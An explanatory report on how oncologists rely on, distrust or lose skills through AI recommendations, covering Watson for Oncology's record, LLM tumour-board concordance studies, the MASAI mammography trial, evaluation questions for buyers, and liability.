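# Clinician distrust, over-reliance and skill loss with AI recommendations in cancer care

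## How AI advises cancer doctors and how reliance on it goes wrong

Cancer doctors now get advice from artificial intelligence (AI) software. It may circle a shadow on a mammogram, grade a tumour from a slide, suggest a drug, or outline the organs that a radiation beam should miss. Most of this software uses neural networks trained on large collections of past scans, slides or texts. An AI recommendation is any output meant to influence a clinical decision, whether it is a mark, score, outline, dose or sentence.

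Doctors can err by rejecting AI advice when it is right or accepting it when it is wrong. Over time, those who work with AI may also get worse at working without it. A hospital that buys these tools has to deal with all three problems at once, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### From the screening scan to the radiation plan

In routine breast screening, software may read a woman's mammogram alongside the radiologist. It marks suspicious spots and scores how likely cancer is, and the radiologist decides whether to call her back. During a colonoscopy, computer-aided detection (CADe) software can draw a box around each possible polyp it finds on the live video, and the doctor holding the scope decides whether to stop and remove it. In their review *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, Roy, Bhoyar and colleagues (2026) rate imaging as the most mature use of AI in cancer care.

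Suppose the radiologist calls her back and she has a biopsy. AI models can use digital images of tissue slides to grade tumours, look for cancer cells in lymph nodes and, in some cancers, infer mutations from an ordinary stained slide. The pathologist decides what goes into the report. Other models combine scans, slides and records into a score for survival or side effects, which her oncologist may or may not use. Roy and colleagues are less enthusiastic about these models, because developers have often built them on one hospital's data and a doctor can't decide what to do from a probability alone.

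Her case then goes to the tumour board, the meeting of specialists that agrees her treatment. The AI here is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that reads and writes text in chatbots. It can summarise her case and recommend treatments, but the board and the patient decide. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* places such tools at the pilot stage, though some doctors already use them outside pilots. In the questionnaire behind *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, 17.1% of respondents had used ChatGPT to prepare for a tumour board or to help with a clinical decision. Specialised products are also arriving. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* describes one from September 2026. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI platform answers clinicians'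 questions, is adding the New York cancer centre's database on what tumour mutations mean for treatment.

Suppose the board decides on surgery followed by radiotherapy. She has a planning CT scan, which can run to a hundred slices, and somebody must outline the tumour area and nearby organs on it, which is called contouring. Software now drafts many of these outlines, and staff correct them. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a study of the professions involved, describes radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists sharing the contouring of organs, but the oncologist is responsible for it and must approve every contour and the treatment plan. AI can also draft the dose, meaning how the radiation should spread through her body. Deep-learning models do this much faster than the simulations that remain the reference method, and the oncologist again approves the result.

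A clinician makes the final decision at every step, but some AI outputs take much more effort to reject than others. A radiologist can reject a mark on a mammogram by not acting on it, whereas a drafted contour goes into the treatment plan unless someone redraws it slice by slice.

### How many oncologists use it, and for what

Surveys of "AI use" tend to mix documentation tools with tools that advise on care. Documentation tools write visit notes, pull old records together and draft letters. Advisory tools mark, score, outline or recommend. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that one panellist at a US oncology conference saw the clearest gains so far in assembling information, which is a documentation task.

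Survey figures that combine awareness of AI with different kinds of use can mislead badly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered US doctors of all specialties, gives a headline figure of 81% for "awareness or use". A smaller share, 72%, had built at least one AI tool into their practice. Only 28% had done so for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis.

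The most reliable figures on AI use in cancer care come from the UK, where the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for radiologists and clinical oncologists, surveys the head of every cancer centre and gets an answer from all of them. The college published its *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* in June 2026. The accompanying statement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, puts the share of centres using AI for at least one purpose at 81% in 2025, up from 63% the year before. Almost all of that use is in radiotherapy planning, where an oncologist checks the outlines. Only 26% of centres used AI to draft reports. The census counts centres, so one where a single oncologist uses the software counts the same as one where everybody does. Given the one-year rise, the figure for late 2026 is probably higher.

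Estimates of how many individual oncologists take advice from AI are much less certain. For *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026) invited all 42 oncologists and trainees in Luxembourg to answer a survey early in 2026, and 25 did. Five of them (20%, 95% confidence interval 9% to 39%) reported using AI for clinical decision support. Even that may be too high, because respondents classified their own use without definitions of the categories, and the researchers note in their discussion that the decision-support users mostly used AI for documentation. The *ROECSG report*, a US survey of radiation oncology, found 85% use, but among 80 people reached largely through professional meetings and mailing lists.

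The distinction between the two kinds of tool is also becoming less clear. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* gives the example of a documentation tool that records the consultation and then suggests a set of orders, at which point it is advising on care. Even a summary that makes no suggestions can affect treatment if it leaves out a past drug reaction.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

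Any piece of advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice, and over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, which produces over-reliance.

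Real cases can be hard to place in the table. A biopsy can show whether a marked spot was cancer, but no comparable test shows where a contour should run. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists a hospital's own contouring philosophy among the factors that affect the software's performance, so an outline that is right for one department may be wrong for another. A doctor who accepts all of the AI's advice without checking it is also hard to spot, because with a decent tool nearly all of that doctor's decisions land in the top left cell. Only a set of cases that includes some AI errors can expose the habit, which is why experimenters have shown radiologists mammograms with wrong AI advice.

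Over-reliance produces two kinds of mistake, one of which is the commission error, or acting on wrong AI advice. For example, contouring software may fail on unusual or distorted anatomy. Suppose earlier surgery has distorted our patient's chest, and the software draws a heart outline that leaves out a strip of muscle close to the breast. The oncologist has just looked through dozens of good slices and approves the outline. The planning system then has no instruction to protect that strip, and some of the radiation hits it.

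An omission error occurs when a clinician misses something because the AI did not flag it. Suppose her previous mammogram, two years earlier, already showed a faint distortion. The software marked nothing, and a radiologist who might have looked closer without it moved on. The missing mark worked as advice that there was nothing to see, so the error belongs in the same cell as the bad contour, even though nobody followed a bad instruction. This kind of error is harder to find afterwards because there is no mark to go back to and perhaps no sign that anyone made a decision.

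### Why "more trust" is the wrong goal

A department that sees its doctors ignoring good advice will want them to trust the software more. To estimate the effect of more trust, suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. Suppose also, generously, that a doctor who rejects wrong advice always finds the right answer, and that one who rejects right advice always reaches a wrong one.

If software gets 90 of 100 recommendations right, a wary doctor who rejects 20 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones makes 77 correct decisions. If a campaign to build trust leads her to reject only 5 right ones and 2 wrong ones, she makes 87, still fewer than the 90 she would get by accepting every recommendation. She improves on the software only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Rejecting 5 right and 8 wrong, for example, would give her 93 correct decisions. But she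 would then accept 87 recommendations, down from 93 after the campaign, so a department that judged her by how often she accepted them would rate her worse performance higher.

*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026), a philosophical article on clinical expertise, describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues. In the trial, doctors with access to an LLM did not significantly outperform doctors with conventional resources, while the LLM alone outperformed both groups. The doctors may have discarded good answers or asked questions in ways that did not draw them out, but the result alone does not show which.

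Distrust and over-reliance can also occur in the same department, because reliance depends on the task. A team may accept AI-drafted contours with little checking, since the drafts are usually good and redrawing is tedious, but refuse to look at a treatment suggestion. Similarly, a breast specialist who argues with the software about breast cancer, where she knows enough to find fault, may take its word on a heart problem. Doctors and other clinicians sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the study that counted them, notes that between 35% and 88% fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty. The study did not record whether clinicians accepted the answers, but questions outside their field are the ones on which they are least able to notice a wrong answer.

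Attitudes are similarly mixed. In Luxembourg, 21 of the 25 respondents supported AI as a decision-support tool and 13 named lack of trust in its outputs as a barrier, so at least nine said both. Among 168 US cancer-care staff in the Association of Cancer Care Centers' *The AI That's Already Here*, 80% worried that over-reliance would weaken clinical judgment or skills, yet 78% of those with hands-on experience found AI helpful in their daily work. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 19 people, nearly all of them cancer-care professionals. Acceptance grew once a tool had become part of the workflow, but interviewees also mentioned over-reliance and less critical review of results. These studies report opinions and did not measure how often clinicians accepted wrong recommendations. Still, their findings make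 it hard to divide staff into those who trust AI and those who need persuading.

### Skill with the AI switched off

Three further terms describe how AI use may affect a clinician's skills over months and years. Deskilling is a decline in a skill the clinician already had, which shows when they work without the AI. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. Mis-skilling is learning an AI system's errors as correct practice. For example, a trainee who studies AI-drawn outlines that all leave out the same strip of heart may learn to leave it out too.

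Writers on the subject do not always distinguish deskilling from over-reliance. Germenis describes some accounts in which skills fade through disuse, and others that also count distorted judgment, including automation bias, as deskilling. Over-reliance and deskilling should be measured separately because they require different tests. Researchers can measure over-reliance by leaving the AI on, including cases it gets wrong, and counting how many of those errors the doctor accepts. To measure deskilling, they can turn the AI off and compare how well the clinician does the task alone with how well the same clinician did it before. A Polish group did roughly this for colonoscopy, comparing examinations done without AI before and after the software was introduced.

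Over-reliance and skill loss can occur separately. A consultant who still contours as well as ever may approve a bad outline at the end of a long day. A colleague who has not drawn a contour by hand for three years may have lost considerable skill, and nobody will notice while the software is available and accurate. But software is sometimes withdrawn. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covered radiotherapy departments in eight NHS trusts, several of which were having to replace their contouring tool because its maker, Mirada, had left the market.

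Lost skill can in time lead to over-reliance, because an oncologist who is no longer sure where the heart ends will not notice that the AI's outline of it stops short. A low score with the AI off does not show whether a clinician lost the skill (deskilling) or never learned it (never-skilling), unless there is an earlier score for the same person. Mis-skilling is more distinctive, because the clinician repeats the software's mistakes when working alone.

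## Checking the evidence behind an AI treatment recommendation

When a doctor keeps rejecting an AI tool's advice, whoever introduced the tool should first check the evidence for that tool to find out whether the doctor is right. The advice may be poor, though fear of liability may also play a part. Evidence for AI treatment advice is often weaker than it looks. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreed to use by 2017, did well in many studies, but doctors still had good reasons to distrust it.

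### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson software became famous in 2011 on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the company later sold a version that recommended cancer treatments. Staff entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into green ("recommended"), orange ("for consideration") and red ("not recommended").

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, traces Watson's recommendations to a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who told the system how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. Watson also searched the medical literature, but the articles it found only accompanied recommendations the doctors had supplied. The search led some customers to believe they were getting a worldwide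 consultation. The system did not learn from whether patients lived or died.

Some of those recommendations had little evidence behind them. The reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was hardly any evidence for any of the options, but each one needed a colour, so the oncologists chose the colours themselves. Hospitals that bought Watson were in effect getting a second opinion from one excellent American hospital.

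Hospitals elsewhere tested Watson mostly by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which it chose the same option as their own doctors. In the table below, the Danish figure comes from Scientific American and the Shanghai figure from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. The others come from a summary in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*.

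| Place | Cancers | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, one hospital | Not stated | About 33% |
| India | Breast, lung, colon, rectal | 93%, 96.4%, 81%, 92.7% |
| China | Breast, lung | 79%, 96.9% |
| Shanghai | Colorectal (250 cases) | 91% |
| Thailand | Nine cancers (590 cases) | 80% to 81% |

Doctors often disagreed with Watson's recommendations for local reasons. Danish doctors complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies, and their hospital decided not to buy it. In one of the Chinese studies, the main reason was cost. Korean researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. The recommendation might have been sound in New York, but a doctor in Seoul who ignored it was not under-relying on AI.

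The figures also depend on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies that compared Watson with teams of specialists. In the 1,738 cases with complete data, the specialists chose one of Watson's green options 55% of the time, an orange one 29% of the time, and a treatment Watson had marked red 10% of the time. Agreement was therefore 84% if orange options count and 55% if only green ones do. The paper's headline figure of 81.5% includes orange options and comes from a slightly different set of cases.

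More serious complaints came out in 2018, when STAT obtained slides that an IBM Watson Health executive had presented the year before. According to Fortune (2018), they described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* adds that the slides attributed these to poor training, based on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. IBM replied that this picture was not accurate or timely. Fortune reported that no patients were harmed, while Healthcare Dive reported only that none died.

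Many doctors lost interest for less dramatic reasons. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, oncologists had already chosen a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer when Watson recommended the same one. When Watson's recommendations differed from the doctors' choices, it could not provide a reason. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that it recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, but the study it displayed as support was of patients whose cancer had spread there.

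The best evidence on whether Watson deserved the distrust comes from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) compared Watson's recommendations with the treatments that the hospital's doctors had chosen without seeing Watson's advice. Where the two differed, a panel of oncologists judged both without knowing which was Watson's.

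Watson and the hospital's doctors differed in 147 of 313 pairs. The panel found only Watson's option unacceptable in 47 of these, only the doctors' in 19 and both in 28. Both options were acceptable in the other 53, where the panel preferred Watson's in 18, the doctors' in 14 and neither in 21. Overall, the doctors had the better option in 61 pairs and Watson in 37. A doctor who rejected Watson whenever it disagreed would therefore have been right more often than wrong, but would have turned down better advice in those 37 pairs.

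Even this comparison favored the hospital, because the panel came from the same hospital and defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practice. But the researchers also excluded cases in which Watson's option was not available in Thailand. This favored Watson, because recommending unavailable treatments was one of its most common failings abroad.

Watson for Oncology ended in 2020, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*, which cites a New York Times article. Advisory Board (2021), summarising the same article, mentions only the end of Watson for Genomics, a sister product. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already cancelled a separate Watson project in 2017, after spending $60 million. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data business to a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion,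 according to Ridley in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*.

### Why agreement with doctors is weak evidence

Suppose a tool agrees with the tumour board in 90 of 100 cases, and both are right in all 90. If the tool is right in eight of the other ten cases and the board in two, the tool gives 98 good recommendations and the board 92. If the tool is right in two and the board in eight, those totals are reversed. Concordance is 90% either way, but the first tool could have improved treatment for eight patients, while the second could have made it worse for eight.

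The 90 cases in which the tool and the board agreed may also include errors, because both can make the same mistake. In Bangkok, the panel did not review the 166 pairs in which Watson and the doctors had chosen identical treatments. But in one of the pairs it did review, it judged both options out of date for a patient with stage III rectal cancer.

Concordance is even weaker evidence if the doctors saw the advice before they decided. In 2017, doctors at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, were following Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Agreement would be that high whether the suggestions greatly improved on patients' previous care or the doctors were relying on them too much.

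A further problem arises when most patients get the same treatment. Suppose 80% of a board's patients receive one standard option. A tool that names that option for everybody, without reading a single record, will agree with the board 80% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each option, the share of cases in which the board chooses it by the share in which the tool does, then adding the results. Here the board chooses the standard option in 0.8 of cases and the tool chooses it in all of them, so that option contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The other options add nothing because the tool never chooses them. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

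*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real study similar to this example. The researchers gave four LLMs the written summaries of 107 cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that a South Korean tumour board had discussed. The board had chosen chemotherapy as the first step in 77 of them. The first row of the table below shows an imaginary tool that always answers "chemotherapy". The last column gives the average share of cases in which the model's answer changed when the researchers asked the identical question again.

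| Tool | Agreement with the board | Kappa | Answer changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "chemotherapy" | 72.0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.434 | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 0.369 | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 0.286 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 0.115 | 28.0% |

The imaginary tool ranks second on agreement alone but last on kappa, as it should. The real models' recommendations reflected some information about the patients, but the models did worse at identifying candidates for surgery, the most important decision in these cancers. Kappa still only measures agreement with the board, so it can reveal a tool that ignores differences between patients, but it can't show whether the tool or the board was right when they disagreed.

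Clinicians normally ask once, but asking GPT-4o the same question again had roughly a three in ten chance of producing a different treatment recommendation. The written justifications did not help reveal this inconsistency. Jo and colleagues examined four cases closely and found the models' reasoning fluent and clinical in tone whether or not the recommendation matched the board's. They advise checking each stated fact against the patient's reports. All four models now have successors, which may well be more consistent, but a hospital can easily run the same test by entering its own cases into the tool several times.

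### Language models and the tumour board

Research on LLM treatment advice has mostly repeated the Watson studies with better software. The review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards* (2025) reports that agreement between AI and boards is usually 70% to 90%. In *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, Prabhakaran, Bell and colleagues (2026) call the board's decision the "gold standard" for such comparisons. Suwanvecho and colleagues had objected that no such standard exists, because doctors' decisions are not always the best ones and a support tool is partly meant to improve them.

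ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a prospective, blinded 2026 study from a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India. The study covered 106 cases from 21 tumour sites, an unusually wide range. Each case went in parallel to the hospital's board and to ChatGPT, running either GPT-4 or GPT-5. The primary endpoint was concordance on the main clinical question in each case, scored on a three-point scale with a maximum of 2.

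The mean score was 1.42, or 71% of the maximum, which is easy to misread because partial agreement earned half marks. ChatGPT and the board agreed fully in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Where they agreed partly, ChatGPT's recommendation was rated preferable more often than the board's (19.8% of all cases against 13.2%). This comparison is more informative than the mean score because it addresses which answer was better, though it still relies on expert opinion.

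Agreement also varied with the type of decision. It was highest on the intent of treatment, such as whether to aim for a cure, at 1.74. Radiotherapy scored 1.68, surgery 1.55 and drug treatment only 1.40. Oncologists might most want advice on choosing between drugs, but an average across all decisions overstates the tool's agreement on that choice.

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, published in August 2026, found the same pattern in a much smaller group. The study tested two LLMs small enough to run on local computers. One matched the board's choice between curative and palliative treatment in 16 of 17 patients, but matched its first-line treatment in only 6. The other matched the first-line treatment in 7.

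That study was also prospective, and it was well designed but small. The board reached its decision as usual, then saw the LLMs' recommendations and could change its decision. It did so for one patient, after a model's recommendation mentioned a follow-up examination that nobody had yet done. This design tests whether the advice improves any decisions, which is what a hospital would want to know. But one changed decision in 17 patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

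The results most favourable to AI come from studies in which experts grade the advice. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), researchers in Split, Croatia, compared AI models' recommendations with a multidisciplinary board's decisions in 100 lung cancer cases. Half the cases dated from before the board knew about the study and half from afterwards. Two oncologists from other hospitals graded both sets of advice from 1 to 5, without labels showing the source. In the cases from after the board knew about the study, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.79 and the board 4.34.

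The model's 4.79 is the average of separate grades for imaging, pathology and treatment advice, whereas the board got a single overall grade, so the two scores are not quite comparable. The model's grade for treatment advice alone was 4.46, and its 95% confidence interval (4.18 to 4.74) overlaps the board's (4.16 to 4.52). Most of the model's apparent lead therefore came from recommending further tests. The researchers had also asked the model for a full report under set headings, so the graders may have been able to guess which text was the model's.

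*An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports a similar success for GatorOnco, a specialised model that looks up current guidelines as it works. In a blind, randomised evaluation, five oncologists at University of Florida Health rated it on a par with the health system's own oncologists. The model had been trained on a vast quantity of that health system's clinical notes, so the raters may have favoured it partly because it reflected their own way of practising. Hospitals elsewhere may not see the same result, for much the same reason that Danish doctors did not take to a New York system.

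Very few studies have compared LLM advice with patient outcomes. In a liver cancer study reported on the oncology news site ecancer, higher agreement between LLM recommendations and the treatment given was associated with worse survival in patients with advanced disease and better survival in those with early disease. The models' recommendations depended more on the size and number of tumours, while the physicians' decisions depended more on liver function. The study did not assign treatments at random, so the patients whose treatment matched the models' advice may have been sicker to begin with. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high agreement score as a sign of good care.

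Rejecting all LLM advice is harder to defend today than distrusting Watson was, because specialists who did not know the source have rated some of it as highly as a tumor board's decisions. But no study described here shows that patients live longer or suffer less when their doctors receive such advice.

### Counting missed cancers: the MASAI trial

Breast screening has much stronger evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial, published in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), randomised 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval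 cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome in MASAI was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. Some are new and others are tumours the radiologists missed. This outcome doesn't depend on whether the radiologist and the software agreed. If both overlook a tumour, a concordance study counts the case as a success, but MASAI would count the tumour as an interval cancer if it was diagnosed before the next screening.

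Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the double-reading group, according to HealthDay (2026). Several outlets reported this as a 12% reduction, which overstates what the trial established. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was meaningfully worse than double reading, and the results showed that it was not.

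Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports a p-value of 0.031 for that difference, so chance is a less likely explanation. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group did not have a higher rate of false alarms. Radiologists also had less reading to do in the AI group. General suspicion of AI would therefore not be a good enough reason for a radiologist to refuse to work with this system in a similar screening programme.

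MASAI's results do not transfer to treatment advice. The trial tested one way of dividing mammograms between software and radiologists, and the software never suggested a drug or an operation. Time also tends to reveal whether a woman had a tumour, whereas a patient's outcome after chemotherapy does not show how she would have done with surgery. To find out whether treatment advice helps, researchers would have to randomly assign patients or whole tumour boards to treatment planning with or without it, then compare survival, side effects and quality of life. Even for screening, MASAI's published results do not show whether fewer women died, although interval cancers are a far better measure than agreement.

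### Questions to ask about a tool

A department can ask a vendor, or a colleague who wants to adopt a tool, the following questions before deciding that a reluctant doctor needs persuading. The order matters because a study with a poor comparator or the wrong patients may not be worth examining further.

1. **What was the tool compared with?** The most useful comparison is between clinicians with the tool and similar clinicians without it. If the study only measured agreement with a board, ask for kappa, for the agreement rate on each type of decision, and for a blinded judgment of the cases in which they differed. It also helps to know how often two boards agree with each other, since no tool can match both when they differ. BEACON, a study due to finish in March 2027, should supply such figures. TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*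 describes its plan to give 100 invented cases to five LLMs and to two independent boards for each group of cancers.

2. **Were the patients like ours?** Ask for results by cancer and stage, because a good average can hide a bad patch. In Shanghai, Watson agreed with the specialists in 91% of colorectal cases overall but in only 72% of stage II rectal cancers. Check that the department can obtain and pay for the drugs the tool recommends. Then run it on a consecutive series of the department's own past cases, including the recurrences and the ones that divided the board. In the South Korean study, those were the cases in which all four LLMs were most likely to differ from the board.

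3. **Which guidelines does it use, and from what date?** Watson's lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering admitted that updating it was a struggle, and recalled a week in which one conference presentation changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide. LLMs can have the same trouble if they rely on what they learned in training. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, a general-purpose model with access to guidelines agreed with the board more often than a specialised medical model without it, though the two differed in other ways as well. Ask who updates the guidelines and how quickly, and whether the version on sale is the one in the study. The Hyderabad results, for instance, mix two generations of ChatGPT.

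4. **What outcome did the study measure?** Agreement is the weakest, expert grading is better, and a change in what happens to patients is what counts. Some papers are candid about this. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* states that it measured neither treatment accuracy nor patient outcomes, only how experts rated the agreement. Even a randomised trial may stop short of patients. FindATrial's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* describes one that randomises 40 junior clinicians in China to write up cases with or without an LLM. It will measure the accuracy of their recommendations and the time they take, which is useful to know but won't show whether anyone's treatment improved.

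5. **Who paid for the study, and who wrote it?** When STAT examined the Watson research in 2017, all but one of the studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Most were positive. MASAI's money came from the Swedish government, a cancer charity and a confederation of regional cancer centres. A company's involvement is a reason to read the methods closely, but not to throw the paper away. IBM employees were among the authors of the Bangkok study, which found Watson's advice unacceptable more often than the doctors' own decisions.

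## Why oncologists resist: liability, autonomy and fear of losing their role

Doctors sometimes reject advice from a tool that works well and suits their patients, and more accuracy figures are then unlikely to change their minds. Participants in Khumalo and Alaqra's interviews described clinicians who resist algorithms that work because they want to feel that their own knowledge gave the correct answer.

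The researchers chose the 19 interviewees from people who knew about AI and whose workplaces had adopted, tested or considered it, so the sample probably included few firm opponents. They grouped the answers under six themes: general views of AI, the organisation, the people in it, the technology, the effects on care, and outside influences such as regulators and vendors. Interviews like these can't show how common the resistance is, but they suggest that a manager should ask about more than the AI's accuracy.

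### Finding out what the objection is

Standard questionnaires do little to explain why oncologists resist AI. In Luxembourg, Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues gave 25 oncologists a fixed list of barriers to AI. Lack of trust was one of the options, but respondents more often ticked a lack of validated tools (17) and legal uncertainty (16). An oncologist who ticks "lack of trust" may think the software is inaccurate, be unable to explain its advice to a patient, or not want to defend it in court.

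A manager can learn more about an oncologist's resistance by going through the last few AI recommendations she rejected and asking what would have made her accept each one. The answer might be written cover from the hospital's insurer, a reason she could repeat to the patient, or ten more minutes in the clinic. Researchers do something similar when they change one detail of an invented case and see whether people judge it differently.

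Oncologists don't always know why they reject an AI tool's advice, and some of their reasons are embarrassing. It is easier to tell a manager that the software is a black box than to admit worrying about what colleagues will think. Records of rejected advice are useful for checking the reasons doctors give. If a doctor ignores the tool only on busy days, the problem is probably lack of time. If she rejects only treatments outside the guidelines, she may be worried about blame, though she may also be right that those treatments don't suit her patients.

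### Who answers for a mistake

*Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) is a well-designed survey, but it is now mostly of historical interest because its responses were collected from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to July 2023. The researchers posted questionnaires to 399 US oncologists chosen at random from a national register and got 204 back, or 52.7% of those that reached an address. More than half of the respondents (53.4%) had no training in AI, and fewer than half were familiar with AI models for clinical decisions.

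When American respondents were asked who should be responsible for legal problems arising from AI, 90.7% named the developers, 47.1% physicians and 43.1% hospitals. In Luxembourg in early 2026, 22 of the 25 oncologists expected the main legal responsibility for AI errors to fall on them. The two groups answered different questions, and an oncologist can easily believe that developers should be responsible while expecting to be held responsible herself.

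Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues argue that their respondents read the law correctly. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of medical AI and the organisations that deploy it, but it doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove a claim against an AI provider. A revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, extends strict liability to software, so a patient can claim against a producer without proving fault. A claim against the doctor still depends on professional standards of care. Telling doctors that responsibility is "shared" is therefore unlikely to reassure them, and the researchers suggest that hospitals arrange indemnity instead.

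US doctors have similar priorities. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 31% ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI, more than ranked any other measure first. But responsibility doesn't always lead to resistance. Several of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees firmly believed they were accountable for errors but did not seem troubled by it, since checking the AI's results was already their job.

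### Blame for rejecting advice and blame for following it

Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with accepted practice. Some legal scholars therefore predicted that doctors would avoid unusual AI advice for fear of being sued if it went wrong. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting the AI's advice can be at least as legally risky as following it.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the US public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case of bleeding in the brain, just over 56% sided against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. In a case of missed lung cancer, 78.7% held the radiologist liable when the AI had found the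 cancer and 63.5% when it had not, according to AZmed, a radiology AI vendor.

When the researchers told jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct alarm fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. That is lower than the share who blamed a radiologist who had no AI. A tool with very few false alarms would presumably give the radiologist less protection, so disagreeing with it could become riskier as it improves.

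Jurors' views of liability also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a further experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered a similar missed bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after. His error and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions.

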